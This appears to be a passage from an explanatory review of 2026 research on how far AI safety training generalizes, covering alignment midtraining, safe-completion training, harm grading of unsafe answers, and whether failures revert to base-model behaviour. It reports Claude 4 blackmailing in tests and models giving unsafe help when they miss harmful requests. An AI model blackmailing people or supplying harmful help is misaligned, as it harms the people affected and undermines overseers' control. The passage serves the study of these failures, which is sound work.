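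OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects of training on documents about AI behaviour were weaker in tests that were less like those documents. The researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on stories and articles about AIs that behaved well or badly, then taught them to reason without giving them any safety training. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, mostly absent or inconsistent in chat, and not significant on average in tasks that required the models to act. The tests also differ in ways other than their similarity to the documents, but the overall pattern is closer to partial transfer than to a single abrupt drop.

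Safe behaviour has carried over better with other training recipes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules they were meant to follow, which substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in tasks with tools. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements in subjects they had not used for training. How far safe behaviour transfers seems to depend heavily on the data and method, so a failure with one recipe does not show that all recipes would fail.

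### Whether judging the answer makes failures milder

A model that has learned only to comply or refuse may give full help whenever it fails to recognise a harmful request. OpenAI's safe-completion training, used for GPT-5 in 2025, scores the content of the answer rather than the choice to comply or refuse, so the model can learn to leave out dangerous details even when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour so that it depends on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the request sought advice on wrongdoing.

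Yuan and colleagues tested whether the remaining failures became less severe. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade the harm in each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. Safe-completion training shifted unsafe answers from the two higher grades towards the two lower ones in both the controlled and production pairs of models.

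On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These production models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole gap. Refusal training had not made harm all-or-nothing in o3, since more than half of its unsafe answers carried low or negligible harm.

Human reviewers saw a smaller improvement in severity. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training cut the number of answers they rated clearly unsafe by 33%. But all unsafe answers, including borderline ones, fell from 13% to 10%, a drop of about 23%, so most of the benefit in these ratings came from having fewer failures rather than milder ones. The share of failures rated clearly unsafe fell by only about an eighth, and that estimate is rough because of rounding.

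The controlled pair differed only in the type of safety training, so the result supports the idea that an all-or-nothing lesson contributes to severe failures. However, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to clearly malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less harmful. The prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, and the experiment did not test whether failures stay milder in an unfamiliar language or when the model uses tools.

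### Whether the model only returns to its starting point

The objection that a base model has no refusals to lose applies here too. A chat model that stops refusing in an unfamiliar setting may be behaving as it would have without safety training. Kutasov and colleagues' account of Claude 4 supports this, because they attribute the blackmail to pretraining habits that safety training failed to replace, rather than to anything the model learned in safety training.

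The objection is a good answer to the claim that safety training makes a model more dangerous than before, but it does not show that the failure is gradual. If a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of requests in one setting and 40% in a slightly different one, the failure is abrupt, even if the rate would have been 40% in both settings without safety training. People who have seen the model refuse reliably may also trust it with tasks they would never give a base model.

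A base model may not produce a valid tool call at all, so some of the harm a chat model can do with tools comes from its training in skills. The right starting point for comparison is therefore a model with the same training in helpfulness and tool use but no safety training. If the safety-trained model did no worse than that model in the unfamiliar setting, the objection would hold. Gupta and colleagues did not include such a model. OpenAI built some for its midtraining study but did not compare them with safety-trained versions.

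Developers can also change a model's default behaviour in unfamiliar settings. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Many of the stories were about everyday conversations and none targeted blackmail, so the improvement extended to a setting that neither the documents nor the fine-tuning had covered.
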